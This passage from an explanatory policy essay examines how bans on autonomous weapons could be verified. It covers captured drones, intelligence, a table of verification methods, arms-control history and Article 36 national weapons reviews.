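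An army can make a captured drone's software harder to examine by encrypting it or having it wiped on impact. It can also claim that the enemy altered the drone after capturing it, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether that is true. The side that captured the drone may not want to publish its findings. If it has discovered that a certain paint pattern confuses the software, for example, it will probably keep this secret so that it can use the pattern to protect itself.

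Spies and satellites can look for weapons programmes as well as individual weapons. The American and Soviet strategic arms agreements of the 1970s relied on each side's own means of observation, including satellites. In their 2013 paper *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann expect national intelligence to reveal any violation large enough to threaten another state's security. They reason that powerful autonomous weapons need long development and testing, which is hard to hide.

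That seems right for a new autonomous bomber. It is less convincing for a drone already flying in a war, because its makers can improve the software using simulations and footage from real attacks, and its test flights look like ordinary missions.

Altmann suggests that an enemy might notice cheating if drones react faster than a person could, or if swarms split into more groups than the available operators could control. A cheat could hide these signs by adding a short delay or attacking with fewer groups, but would lose some of the advantage of autonomy. A government that alleges cheating may also have to reveal how it knows, or ask others to trust it.

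### What already works and what is still a proposal

| Method | Already in use | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed records | Hashing software, and routine recording of remotely controlled attacks | Glass boxes on weapons that survive deliberate cheating |
| Visible limits | Counting and measuring missiles and tanks | A reliable count of small drones |
| Software inspection | Testing code with its owner's help | A way to know that the same code is still on every drone in wartime |
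| Security chips | Tamper-resistant chips in commercial products | A chip that an army cannot replace |
| Captured weapons | Identifying parts | Reliable proof of whether a person approved an attack |
| National intelligence | Finding ships, silos and large test programmes | Detecting a changed setting |

Altmann's list of unfinished work includes building and testing the glass boxes and systematically studying how someone might cheat. He reports that an American national commission on AI considered arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for ways to verify it. He thinks checks after an attack could give adequate certainty. This is too optimistic for a rule that covers every single attack, because an army could easily leave the glass box off. A government that used forbidden drones every day for a year would find it much harder to hide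 this, especially if its enemy captured some.

Better technology might not persuade governments to accept inspections. Altmann says governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing arms control. After the US Senate rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1999, the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published technical studies of the ban in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified it.

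*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Technology did not get worse in those years, so the explanation is probably political. Wan and colleagues think rivals accept inspections when they trust each other somewhat and both have a lot to lose from secret cheating.

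### National reviews of new weapons

The agreed elements rely on a weaker check, in which each government reviews its own weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, parties that study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit it "in some or all circumstances". Unlike a check after an attack, a review can stop an unlawful weapon before it reaches soldiers or restrict how they use it.

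Few states are known to do this. In 2006, nine had told the Red Cross that they had a review process. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, later counted at least twenty. Two of them, the United States and Israel, are not parties to the protocol, so her count includes about 18 of its 174 parties, or one in ten. Some governments may review weapons without announcing it or rely on an ally's review, so the true number could be higher. It could also be lower, because the count includes states that only said they complied.

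The quality of reviews can vary widely. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that the law does not require a permanent committee, so a single official can do the work. Reviewers need to understand the test results, but even an AI system's makers cannot always explain its behaviour. If reviewers approve a drone in January and engineers retrain its software in June, the January tests may be a poor guide to what it will attack in July. China and Brazil have questioned how useful reviews are for autonomous weapons.

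A review can still help a government that wants to obey the law but is unsure about its own software. It does much less to reassure a rival, because Article 36 does not require states to publish the results. Russia told the Group of Governmental Experts in 2019 that it complies with Article 36, but Ukraine has no right to find out whether Russian lawyers reviewed the V2U or what they concluded.
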